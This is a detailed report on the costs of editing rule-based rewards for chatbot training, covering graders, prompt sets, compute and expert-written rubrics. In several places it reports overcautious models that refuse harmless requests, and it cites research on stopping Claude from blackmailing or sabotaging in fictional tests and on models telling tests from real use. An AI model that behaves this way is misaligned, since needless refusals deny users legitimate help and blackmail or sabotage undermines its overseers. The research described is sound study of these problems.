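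Newer graders can still misapply negatively worded criteria. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response made up entirely of such questions. The model correctly explained that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met. Asking whether a refusal "contains a short apology" and giving "yes" a negative weight avoids this problem.

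Labels for unchanged criteria remain valid, but the grader's verdicts on those criteria may change. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation (2026)* compared judging criteria one at a time with judging them all in a single call. For Qwen3-32B on medical conversations, the two methods agreed on 89% of individual verdicts, but they agreed on every verdict for only 36% of responses. Random variation can't explain this, since graders repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when nothing changed. If a grader reads the whole rubric at once, rewording the rule about apologies could therefore change its verdicts on judgemental language. After an edit, the developer should rerun the grader on all the old gold labels, which takes computing but no human time. OpenAI's 2024 system avoids the problem by grading each proposition separately.

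The old labels are also useful when the rule stays the same and the developer switches to a newer grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift (2026)* recommends keeping a fixed set of items and scoring them with the new grader before using it for anything else. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the developer can adjust for the difference. If the items now rank in a different order, the developer has to score everything again with the new grader.

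## Where do the prompts that exercise a new rule come from?

Once a grader applies a new rule correctly, the developer still needs a *prompt set* of user requests for which the model sometimes follows the rule and sometimes doesn't. Reinforcement learning works from differences between scores, so a rule has no effect when all the responses score the same on it. For example, when a user asks for a pancake recipe, none of the model's responses contains an apology, so a rule about apologies adds the same amount to every score.

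Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, work out how often a prompt goes to waste under GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response with the average for its prompt. If the model writes $G$ responses and each earns the reward with probability $p$, the chance that they all get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

They were studying maths problems, but the formula works for any yes-or-no criterion. With 16 responses per prompt, it gives these figures:

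| Responses that follow the rule | Prompts on which the rule has no effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 85% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 98% |

This is a problem for a developer who wants to remove apologies from refusals. If earlier training taught the model to apologise in 99% of them, reversing the criterion changes nothing on 85% of the prompts, even though every prompt is on topic. Imitation training on new ideal refusals helps because the model starts to give some responses without an apology before reinforcement learning begins. When Mu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage for their own rules, 62% of a smaller model's hard refusals had the ideal style, compared with 77% when they included it.

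### Requests just outside the rule

A model trained only on requests it should refuse can learn to refuse everything. To prevent this, Mu and colleagues included equal numbers of prompts the model should answer and prompts it should flatly refuse, 2,679 of each in the training set by human count. Some of the prompts to answer were ordinary, and others were borderline, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence or write a story in which a character commits suicide.

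Several experiments on smaller models varied the mix of prompts. Changing the ratio of refusal prompts to safe ones involved a tradeoff between safety and avoiding needless refusals. Using a larger share of the safety prompts made the model safer and slightly more likely to refuse safe requests, but refusal style improved most. The default mix had only about a quarter as many self-harm prompts as safe ones, and the style of the model's responses to self-harm prompts was poor. Adding enough self-harm prompts to match the number of safe ones improved that style without harming the other safety results.

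About 300 prompts of each type were enough to fit the weights of the reward formula. But the language model has far more to learn, and the experiment on refusal style suggests that it benefits from thousands of prompts.

Later work supports choosing safe prompts that closely resemble the unsafe ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how safety training can teach a model to refuse whenever it sees words or phrases from the harmful examples. Harmless prompts built around the same phrases reduced needless refusals more than a general collection of harmless prompts did, and fewer were needed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a language model to turn each harmful prompt into a paraphrase that the trained model should refuse and a similar request that it should answer. These pairs mainly reduced needless refusals on other requests of the same kind. For harmless requests that merely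 sound dangerous, the reduction came from a separate set of prompts, so training on one type of similar safe prompt may not reduce refusals of another type.

### Finding rare requests in user traffic

Real conversations are the obvious source, and for common topics a developer can collect thousands of prompts with an existing classifier, as Mu and colleagues did. Rare situations are much harder to find. In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, with help from clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To find 1,000 of them, a developer would have to screen about

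$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.0001} = 10{,}000{,}000$$

messages. Suppose a filter has 90% recall, meaning that it catches 90% of the real cases, and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It returns 900 real cases and about 100,000 false ones. The same filter would do somewhat better on the other two situations that the update covered.

| Possible signs of | Share of messages | Messages that contain 1,000 cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms |
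|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 10 million | 900 | 100,000 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.03% | 3.3 million | 900 | 33,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 2 million | 900 | 20,000 |

People or a language model then have to sort the flagged messages. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for a simpler labelling task: at most $0.0025 per example with a self-hosted language model, about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and £0.41 for three crowdworkers. At those rates, sorting the 100,900 messages flagged for psychosis or mania would cost about $250, $36,000 or £41,000. Running the self-hosted model on all ten million messages would cost up to $25,000, so the first filter is worth using even if 99 of every 100 messages it flags are false positives.

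If the second model catches 95% of the real cases and passes 1% of the false alarms, a person is left with about 855 real cases and 1,000 false ones. That is probably optimistic, since the first filter has already selected the messages that are easiest to mistake for real cases. Some false alarms are still useful. For example, a message from someone upset about being monitored at work might set off a filter for delusions, and it would make a good prompt that falls just outside the rule.

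Real traffic also looks less like a test, an advantage that is hard to imitate. A model that learns a rule only on prompts that look like tests might not follow it elsewhere. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next response. They also asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of traditional test material as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Much of this difference came from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, so a well-written chat prompt might be harder to recognise as a test.

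OpenAI's team analysed about 1.3 million conversations, only from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, taking one message from each conversation would yield about 130 such prompts. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. An outside developer can use WildChat, but its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. When OpenAI's team used WildChat to predict how often new models would misbehave, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent ChatGPT traffic.

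### Writing prompts by hand

People can write prompts for situations that are too rare to find. Writing 1,000 of them would cost about $1,300 to $1,550 at the rate Anthropic paid per sample in its 2022 red-teaming project, far less than having crowdworkers sort 100,000 false alarms. But a crowdworker who has never met anyone in a manic episode will write what they imagine such a person sounds like. Handwritten prompts may be most valuable in small numbers, as examples for a language model to expand on.

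### Generating prompts and checking them

Generated prompts cost very little. *MemBuilder* (2026), a project on memory for chatbots, paid $70 for Claude 4.5 Opus to write 12,000 questions with answers, or about 0.6 cents each. But many generated prompts may be unusable. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 40 requests on each of four topics, including loneliness and substance use, and kept the best 20. If a developer needed 3,000 prompts and discarded half the candidates, generating 6,000 would cost about $35 at MemBuilder's price. Having one crowdworker check each candidate would add about $500 at the eight cents per item that Hakimi and colleagues paid, and probably more for long prompts.

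The bigger difficulty is getting the right prompts. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes open-source software for turning policies into training data, a model asked only for unsafe examples applies its own standard of what is unsafe instead of the developer's policy. Its examples are often harmless, and training on them as if they were violations leads to needless refusals. Many model licences also forbid using a model's output to train other models.

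Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, show how many generated prompts it can take to bring out a behaviour. They wrote specifications for eight behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have emotions or urging a user to stay because it would be lonely. For each behaviour, software divided the specification into 20 subcategories and generated 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios. The team ran these on three models at a time and had a language model check every response for all eight behaviours.

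Only 2.7% of the resulting 373,873 labels were positive. This is partly because each prompt targeted only one of eight behaviours, but perfect prompts would still have given 12.5%. The 47,062 responses contained about 10,000 positives, so at most about a fifth of them showed the behaviour that the prompt was meant to bring out. That average could come from prompts that each bring out the behaviour a fifth of the time, which are excellent for reinforcement learning, or from a set in which a fifth of the prompts always do and the rest never do, which is useless. To find out which it is, the developer has to sample several responses to each prompt from the model about to be trained.

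Generated prompts can also miss whole kinds of conversation. Akpinar and colleagues left out role-play to measure only the model's claims about itself. They then tested their detectors on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The language-model judge flagged 26.7% of responses for claiming a physical body, far more than the classifiers trained on the generated data did. Most of the flagged responses contained stage directions between asterisks. The specification alone wasn't enough to determine whether the classifiers had missed real violations or the judge had misclassified fiction as literal claims.

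The gap also appears on topics that a developer hasn't deliberately excluded. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users and compared how the simulated and real users behaved. They grouped similar behaviour into clusters and measured how differently the two populations were spread across them, on a scale where zero means identical. Two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks, while the best general-purpose models differed from real users by about 0.25 and 0.47. These models came fairly close to real users in what they asked for and the background they gave, but not in how they expressed it. Combining simulators with different habits narrowed the gap, so a developer may do better with several generators than with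 a larger batch from one.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that variety matters more than quantity. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional tests. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations where users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Claude drafted the users' requests from sections of Anthropic's written principles, then reviewed and improved its drafts. The prompts were not the only reason the training worked, because leaving out that review hardly changed the result, while leaving out a similar rewrite of the responses raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%.

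### Deciding which rule applies to each prompt

A prompt is useful only if the developer knows how the model should respond to it. The automatic labels in Mu and colleagues' rule-based system matched people's decisions 85 to 96% of the time, depending on the type of response. If those rates hold for the training set, about 700 of its 5,871 prompts had a label that a person would have changed.

The automatic labels erred mostly towards treating prompts as safe. People marked 2,679 training prompts for a hard refusal, but the automatic labels got only about 2,280 of those right, and nearly all the rest must have been labelled as safe requests. Training therefore rewarded the model for answering roughly one in seven of the requests that people would have refused outright. The rules for safe requests also penalised disallowed content, which limits the damage, but it would still be worth having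 a person spend a few hours checking the prompts near the boundary.

### What an edit can reuse

Collecting new comparisons takes most of this work too. Annotators need prompts that bring out the behaviour before they can compare responses, and the reinforcement learning that follows needs them too. Mu and colleagues used the same prompts for both methods. A developer who edits a rule also needs some more conversations for the gold set, while one who collects comparisons usually pays people to decide what each prompt calls for.

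Whether a developer needs new prompts at all depends mainly on the edit.

| Edit | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Change how the model responds to the same requests | Reuse the old set, if responses still vary |
| Move the boundary of a rule | Reuse the old set, relabel prompts near the boundary and add new near misses |
| Cover a new situation | Find or generate new prompts for training and testing, including near misses |

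Removing apologies from hard refusals belongs in the first row, while OpenAI's 2025 update belongs partly in the last. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on 13 sets of test prompts for disallowed content. Eleven already existed, including two on self-harm. The company had to create the other two, one for emotional reliance and one for psychosis, mania and delusions, and it built them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

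Developers can sometimes extend an old set of prompts with little work. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user messages from existing safety prompts and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed to use. Mixing these prompts into training produced a small but significant improvement on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

A set of prompts also becomes less useful as the model learns. On OpenAI's new mental health test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% with the update. If a training set had the same pass rates and every prompt were equally hard, all 16 responses to a prompt would get the same verdict on about 30% of prompts, up from under 1%. The next edit to that rule would need harder prompts, whether the developer changed a criterion or collected new comparisons.

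## How much computing does an edit need?

A developer who already has a rule, a checked grader and a set of prompts still has to refit the reward, run the grader on every rollout and retrain the model. Refitting costs almost nothing. Grading a training run of moderate size costs about $2,600 at one recently reported price, and from $150 to $41,000 with other graders. Retraining can cost a few hundred dollars for a small model on a rented service, and far more for a large one. A developer who collects new comparisons needs the same retraining but much less grading, so an edit can easily use more computing than collecting comparisons would.

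### Refitting the reward

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights of their reward formula in 1,000 steps of a standard optimiser, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The laptop needs the grader's answers on some example responses before it can start. To reverse the rule about apologies, the developer would generate a new ideal refusal for each of about 2,500 hard-refusal prompts and have the grader judge each refusal on all 15 propositions. Those roughly 38,000 verdicts would cost about $70 at the price used below. Using only 300 prompts, which were enough for a good fit, would cost about $8. The old flawed responses need no new verdicts if the developer saved the grader's answers.

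The developer can then test the new reward on responses held out from the fitting by counting how often a flawed response outscores the ideal one. This takes seconds and can catch a bad reward before a training run, but it will not catch every problem, because during training the model will write responses that nobody thought to include.

### What "without the need for extensive retraining" can mean

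OpenAI explained in a 2024 announcement that the rule-based score is an extra signal in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the chatbot's parameters. Editing a rule therefore doesn't change the chatbot until PPO runs again.

Even a very small edit requires another training run. When Mu and colleagues multiplied their hand-set scores by ten, they could see the effect on refusals only after a second round of reinforcement learning.

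OpenAI's phrase is true of the grader, a fixed language model that doesn't need retraining when a rule changes. It could also be true of edits that fit a company's training schedule. Mu and colleagues assume that a developer periodically trains a pretrained model, using imitation and reinforcement learning, to match an updated policy. An edit that can't wait needs its own training run, but one that can wait for the next scheduled run adds only its own prompts and grader calls to the computing already planned.

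That run might be short if the developer could start from the finished chatbot and correct a single habit. Mu and colleagues didn't test this. They started every run from a model fresh from imitation training and mixed the safety prompts with ordinary ones, so their results don't show how much training a small correction takes or whether it would disturb other behaviour. They did find that refusal style suffered most when the model saw fewer safety prompts, which suggests that very short updates may work poorly for style.

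### The price of grading a run

In a system that grades each criterion separately, the grading bill for one pass over the prompts is

$$\text{cost} = P \times G \times K \times c$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts, $G$ the number of rollouts per prompt, $K$ the number of criteria and $c$ the price of one verdict. Take 6,000 prompts, close to the 5,871 in OpenAI's training set, with 16 rollouts each, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and 15 criteria, as for hard refusals. The grader then has to give

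$$6{,}000 \times 16 \times 15 = 1{,}440{,}000$$

verdicts. Han and Kim, whose October 2026 experiment on rewriting unclear criteria used five graders, paid $236.69 for 129,770 requests, or about $0.0018 each. At that price, the pass costs about $2,600.

This price is probably too low for training. Han and Kim used batch processing, in which the provider returns the answers when it has spare capacity. *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list for AI models on its cloud service, lists batch processing at half the ordinary price for many models. Reinforcement learning can't wait for a batch because it needs the scores before the next update. Han and Kim's requests took almost 24 hours, and at the same rate 1.44 million requests would take 11 days. At twice the price, the pass would cost about $5,250.

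The price is also an average over five quite different graders, from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All ran with reasoning set low or off and with tight limits on output length. A grader given a long policy and a few worked examples with every request would cost more.

However, the developer may need fewer than 16 rollouts per prompt. GRPO needs several because it compares responses to the same prompt, while PPO can learn from one. If Mu and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, the grader produced only about 84,000 verdicts on safety prompts in a pass, which would cost about $150 at Han and Kim's price.

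After an edit to even one criterion, the grader has to judge all 15 criteria on every rollout, because the rollouts are new. The 15th criterion accounts for 96,000 verdicts, or $175, but a developer who runs the training only to add that criterion also pays for the verdicts on the other 14.

### Which grader, and how much reasoning

The choice of grader affects the cost more than anything else in the formula. Suppose each request contains 1,000 tokens of policy, examples, prompt and response, and the grader answers in 10. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices. AWS charges $0.15 and $0.60 for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, which always reasons before it answers.

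| Grader | 1.44 million verdicts, no reasoning | With 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $150 | $510 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | always reasons | $660 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $3,000 | $10,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $12,100 | $40,900 |

Reasoning roughly triples the cost because tokens written cost five times as much as tokens read, but it can't always be skipped. Han and Kim first ran Luna without reasoning and had to raise the reasoning setting when it failed a simple check of whether it scored obviously good responses above obviously bad ones.

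Caching lowers the bill because every request about a criterion repeats the same policy and examples, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has recently processed. If 700 of the 1,000 tokens repeat, Sol's bill without reasoning falls from $3,000 to about $1,200. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, caching cut the cost of separate calls to Luna from $3.45 to $1.84.

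### Putting several criteria in one call

A developer could also ask about all 15 criteria at once, which reduces 1.44 million requests to 96,000. The bill falls much less than that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two methods on the same material:

| Grader | One call per criterion | One call per rubric | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | $3.12 | $2.00 | 36% |

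This is probably because the grader writes something about every criterion either way, and written tokens cost more. These savings would reduce the cost of the $2,600 pass to between $1,400 and $1,700. The saving would probably be larger with a longer rubric.

The model may learn less from the cheaper scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared models trained with the two kinds of grading, and grading everything in one call gave the better average result in only 6 of 16 comparisons. In all eight settings where the researchers measured ties, one-call grading also gave a larger share of prompts the same reward for every response. With GRPO, the developer pays to generate and grade the 16 responses to such a prompt for no benefit.

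The harm from grading several criteria in one call depends on the material. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested graders on the work of AI agents. On research tasks, combining criteria changed the graders' overall scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding tasks, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. A two-sentence refusal is much easier to keep track of than an agent's coding session, so a developer who edits a refusal rule might be able to combine criteria without much harm. The developer could easily check by running the gold set with the criteria combined and then with one per call.

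The same tests suggest that asking the grader repeatedly and taking a vote is poor value. Nine votes instead of one improved scores by 0.3 to 0.9 points. For the example run, that would raise the cost from $2,600 to almost $24,000.

### What a larger grader buys

Mu and colleagues ran their 21 propositions on graders of four sizes. They also measured how often the fitted reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

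| | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, as a share of the large model's | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Mean accuracy on the gold set | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Ranking errors, hard refusals | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ranking errors, soft refusals | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Ranking errors, requests to answer | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

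The smallest grader was less accurate than a coin flip. But the ranking errors are much lower than you would expect from the accuracies, especially for hard refusals. The medium grader correctly judged whether a response said it couldn't comply only 29% of the time, but its reward still ranked hard refusals almost perfectly. This is probably due to the fitting, because the formula can give a negative weight to the answer of a grader that is consistently wrong, and the other propositions also carry information.

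A small grader's mistakes cancel out less on requests that the model should answer, because the reward has to separate a good answer from a mediocre one or a needless refusal. When Mu and colleagues trained the same medium-sized chatbot with each grader, safety stayed about the same, but larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. They think small graders mostly encouraged the chatbot to refuse. Refusal style was good with small graders, worse with medium-sized ones and good again with the largest.

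A developer who saves money on the grader is more likely to end up with a model that refuses harmless requests than with an unsafe one. A test of only dangerous prompts would miss this problem.

These graders are from 2024, and their sizes don't correspond to today's price list. Mu and colleagues presumably wrote the grader's instructions with the large model in mind, which would make the smaller ones look worse. A cheap current model might well match the 93.6%. Checking this on a gold set like OpenAI's takes about 7,600 verdicts, which would cost around $3 with Luna and $215 with GPT-6.2 Astra, both with reasoning. It makes sense to try several graders before spending thousands on a run.

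The developer can also use different graders for different criteria. If Luna is accurate enough on ten of the 15 criteria and Sol grades only the other five, a pass without reasoning costs about $1,100 instead of $3,000.

### What the training run costs

Published computing costs for reinforcement learning runs vary widely. Zhu and Kang give two examples in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, cost $360, while training MiniMax-M1, a general reasoning model, cost about $500,000. Unlike behaviour edits, both runs taught a model to solve harder problems, which usually takes long responses and a lot of trial and error, whereas a refusal is a sentence or two.

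SkyRL-SQL used about 600 examples, at $0.60 each, and MiniMax-M1 used 140,000, at $3.57 each. At those rates, training on 6,000 prompts would cost $3,600 to $21,400. This estimate is crude because the cost depends on model size, response length and the number of passes over the data, but it puts the cost of training at the same order of magnitude as the cost of grading, or somewhat higher.

Hosted services give a more direct price for a small update. AWS charges $80 per hour of training for two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B. The developer can write the reward in Python or, according to AWS's announcement of the service, choose another model as the judge and write instructions for it. To change the reward, the developer edits the code or instructions, starts a training run, and pays for the hours it takes.

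OpenAI offers a similar service for its o4-mini model at $100 per hour, but it closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives the example of a run with four hours of training, which costs $400. Four hours would cost $320 on AWS. The example run from the formula might not fit into four hours, though, because the grader would have to return 100 verdicts every second.

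OpenAI bills a grader model's tokens separately, and the hourly training charge also covers the time spent waiting for the grader's scores. The company warns that a grader that reasons may take ten times as long as one that doesn't. Suppose grading takes 24 minutes of the four-hour run. A grader ten times slower would take four hours by itself, so the run would last 7.6 hours and cost $760 instead of $400, plus the charge for the reasoning tokens.

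These prices apply to small or older models. A company that edits a rule for its main chatbot trains a much larger model on its own hardware.

The finished model also needs testing. Mu and colleagues found that results varied a lot near the end of training, so they averaged the results from five saved versions of each model. Grading all five on their 1,338 test prompts would take about 97,000 verdicts, which would cost $177 at Han and Kim's price. They also ran four tests of general ability to check that training on refusals hadn't made the model worse at other things.

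### What the comparison route pays

Most of this computing is the same whichever way the developer changes the reward.

| Computing | Criterion edit | New comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Example responses | Ideal and flawed ones, to fit the weights | Several per prompt, for people to judge |
| Building the reward | Minutes on a laptop | Training a reward model |
| Scoring each rollout | One grader call per criterion | One pass through the reward model |
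| Imitation training | Same | Same |
| Reinforcement learning | Same | Same |
| Testing | Same | Same |

Training a reward model can take more computing than the number of new comparisons suggests. In OpenAI's baseline, the safety comparisons were about 1% of the reward model's data, so retraining it from scratch means processing about a hundred times as much data as people had just labelled.

Once trained, a reward model takes much less computing to run than a grader. It reads a prompt and a response, perhaps 300 tokens, and returns a number. For 96,000 rollouts, it reads about 29 million tokens. The grader in the example reads 1,000 tokens per rollout for each of 15 criteria, or 1.44 billion in total, about 50 times as many. In OpenAI's system, the edit needs even more computing by comparison, because the rule-based run also needs the helpfulness reward model to score the same rollouts.

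A developer can get some of this saving without asking people for comparisons by training a reward model on a language model's choices, as Bai and colleagues did. Grading four responses to each of 6,000 prompts on 15 criteria would take 360,000 verdicts, at a one-time cost of about $660. Every later run could use the reward model. Mu and colleagues avoided this approach because part of the rule can be lost in the process, as happened in the first version of their human-data baseline.

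The grading for one pass costs as much as about 2,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each, the price Banerjee and colleagues used. The developer pays for grading again with each training run. If the first two attempts turn out badly and the third works, the grading has cost about $7,900, while a developer using human comparisons has paid the annotators once, provided the comparisons are sound. If they aren't, that developer has to fix the data and train a new reward model before trying again.

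## What does it cost when a rule needs professional judgement?

When a rule concerns medicine, law or finance, the developer has to pay professionals to help define it, label the gold set, or both. For example, anyone can tell whether a refusal contains an apology, but it takes clinical training to judge whether a chatbot has responded safely to someone who believes that aircraft are putting thoughts in their head. Professionals' time costs far more than crowdworkers' time, and professionals often disagree with one another.

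### OpenAI's mental-health update

The obvious public example is OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT, which covered the rare conversations described earlier, those involving psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or emotional reliance. Staff wrote detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, describing what these conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. They also revised the Model Spec to state explicitly that the model should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond with empathy to possible delusions, and pay attention to indirect hints of suicide risk.

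More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped over a few months. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, or giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the new model with older ones by reviewing more than 1,800 responses (the three samples total 1,814).

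| Conversations | Responses reviewed | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | Automated test: acceptable responses, August model to new model | Real use: estimated fall in unacceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

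On the automated psychosis test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while clinicians found a drop of only 39%. The two figures compare the new model with different predecessors, so they needn't match. Both improvements are large, but the clinicians' figures are more independent evidence, because the automated tests scored responses against the same guides that OpenAI used to teach the model.

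The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

In its post, OpenAI gives no cost and doesn't separate training labour from evaluation labour. An ideal response, for instance, could serve as a training example or as a reference for a grader. OpenAI also doesn't say whether a grader applied the guides as criteria during reinforcement learning, so this may not strictly be a criterion edit.

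Only the cost of the review can be roughly estimated. At five minutes per response, the time Unell and colleagues assumed for a medical label, reviewing 1,814 responses would take 151 hours with one clinician per response, or 453 with three. That would cost about $15,000 to $45,000 at $100 an hour, or five times as much at Unell and colleagues' rate of $500. New comparisons would have needed the same review, guides and advice, so the expense of the 170 clinicians can't be attributed only to editing a rule.

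### The price of writing criteria

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of expert hours in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. They studied Hyperscribe, software that turns recordings of medical appointments into notes, and had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases. For each rubric, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. A grader scored the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

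The clinicians logged 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 rubrics that passed (3,060 according to the paper's table), or one per 17.7 minutes of work. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $91,900, or about $29.50 per rubric that passed. But the study used only 1,646 of them, two per case, which raises the cost to about $56 per rubric used. The lower figure is right for a developer who can use every rubric that passes.

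Much of the expense came from failed drafts. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and almost half didn't pass. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference" between the best note and the worst.

Lawyers cost more per rubric, mainly because their rubrics were longer. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid qualified legal experts in China to write reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions. Three experts worked on each question, for $44 to $74 apiece, for a total of about $154,000, or $177 per question. After quality control, 649 questions and 12,337 criteria remained, at a cost of $237 per question, or about $12.50 per criterion. (Up to 40 of those questions came from another benchmark with their rubrics already written, so the real cost is a little higher.) The clinicians' rubrics had a median of five criteria and cost about $11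 per criterion, which is surprisingly close given the different professions and countries.

Applying a finished rubric is much cheaper than writing one. Chen and colleagues paid each of three experts about $1.50 per question to score six models' answers to 50 of the questions. That is roughly a thirtieth to a fiftieth of the price of writing the answer and rubric.

Two projects have done this kind of work on a larger scale. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI recruited 182 professionals in law and finance. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. OpenAI's HealthBench drew on 262 physicians.

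| Project | Experts | Tasks | Criteria | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 20 | 823 | about 5 per rubric | $91,900 |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 per task | 872 written, 649 kept | 12,337 | $154,000 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 182 | 1,100 | 19,356 | about $230,000 at $12 per criterion |
| HealthBench | 262 | 5,000 | 48,562 | about $580,000 at $12 per criterion |

The last two costs are extrapolations, and are probably low for American lawyers and doctors.

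### One rubric per prompt, or one rule for many

In each of these projects, most criteria fit only one task. One of the legal criteria, for example, checks whether an answer cites Article 456 of China's Civil Code, which doesn't help grade an answer about unfair dismissal. Having experts write a separate rubric for each of 6,000 training prompts would cost about $335,000 at the clinicians' $56 per rubric, or $1.4 million at the lawyers' $237. A rule that applies to every prompt costs the same to write however many prompts there are.

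Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a shared rubric of this kind that covers all conversations involving a risk of suicide. Clinicians use it to judge whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. They answer through a form with 30 items, each with its own definition.

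Six clinicians from Spring Health, a mental-health company, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, for a total of 270 forms. The conversations ran to as many as 4,000 words, so 20 minutes per form seems a fair guess. That would be 90 hours of work, or $9,000 at $100 an hour. The labels can be used to check any grader that applies the rubric, however many conversations it will score.

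Overall, the four language models used as graders agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement described earlier, was between 0.77 and 0.82 for the models and 0.77 among the clinicians. But the models recognised only 77 to 85% of the behaviour that the majority rated as potentially harmful, and for a safety rule those misses matter more than overall agreement.

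Later edits also take less expert time with a shared rubric. If the developer decides that a chatbot must always remind users it is an AI, someone can rewrite one item and have clinicians recheck it on the 90 conversations. With 6,000 separate rubrics, an expert would need 200 hours to check them all, even at two minutes each.

Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, such as questions with missing facts or urgent deadlines, and then wrote criteria for each question, some based on those standards. To change how a model should handle missing facts, a developer would start with the shared standard but would still have to find and revise every criterion based on it.

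Some professional judgements can't be written as a shared rule because they depend on the individual case. For example, whether a medical note is correct depends on what the doctor and patient said. But the edits that companies describe as cheap mostly concern the model's behaviour, and OpenAI's mental-health guides also cover whole classes of conversation.

### Letting a model write the draft

Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each of their 823 cases. These rubrics cost about $14, or $0.02 each, which is less than a thousandth of what the clinicians' rubrics cost. They ranked ten notes per case with each rubric, for seven versions of the software, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

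| Version of the software | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
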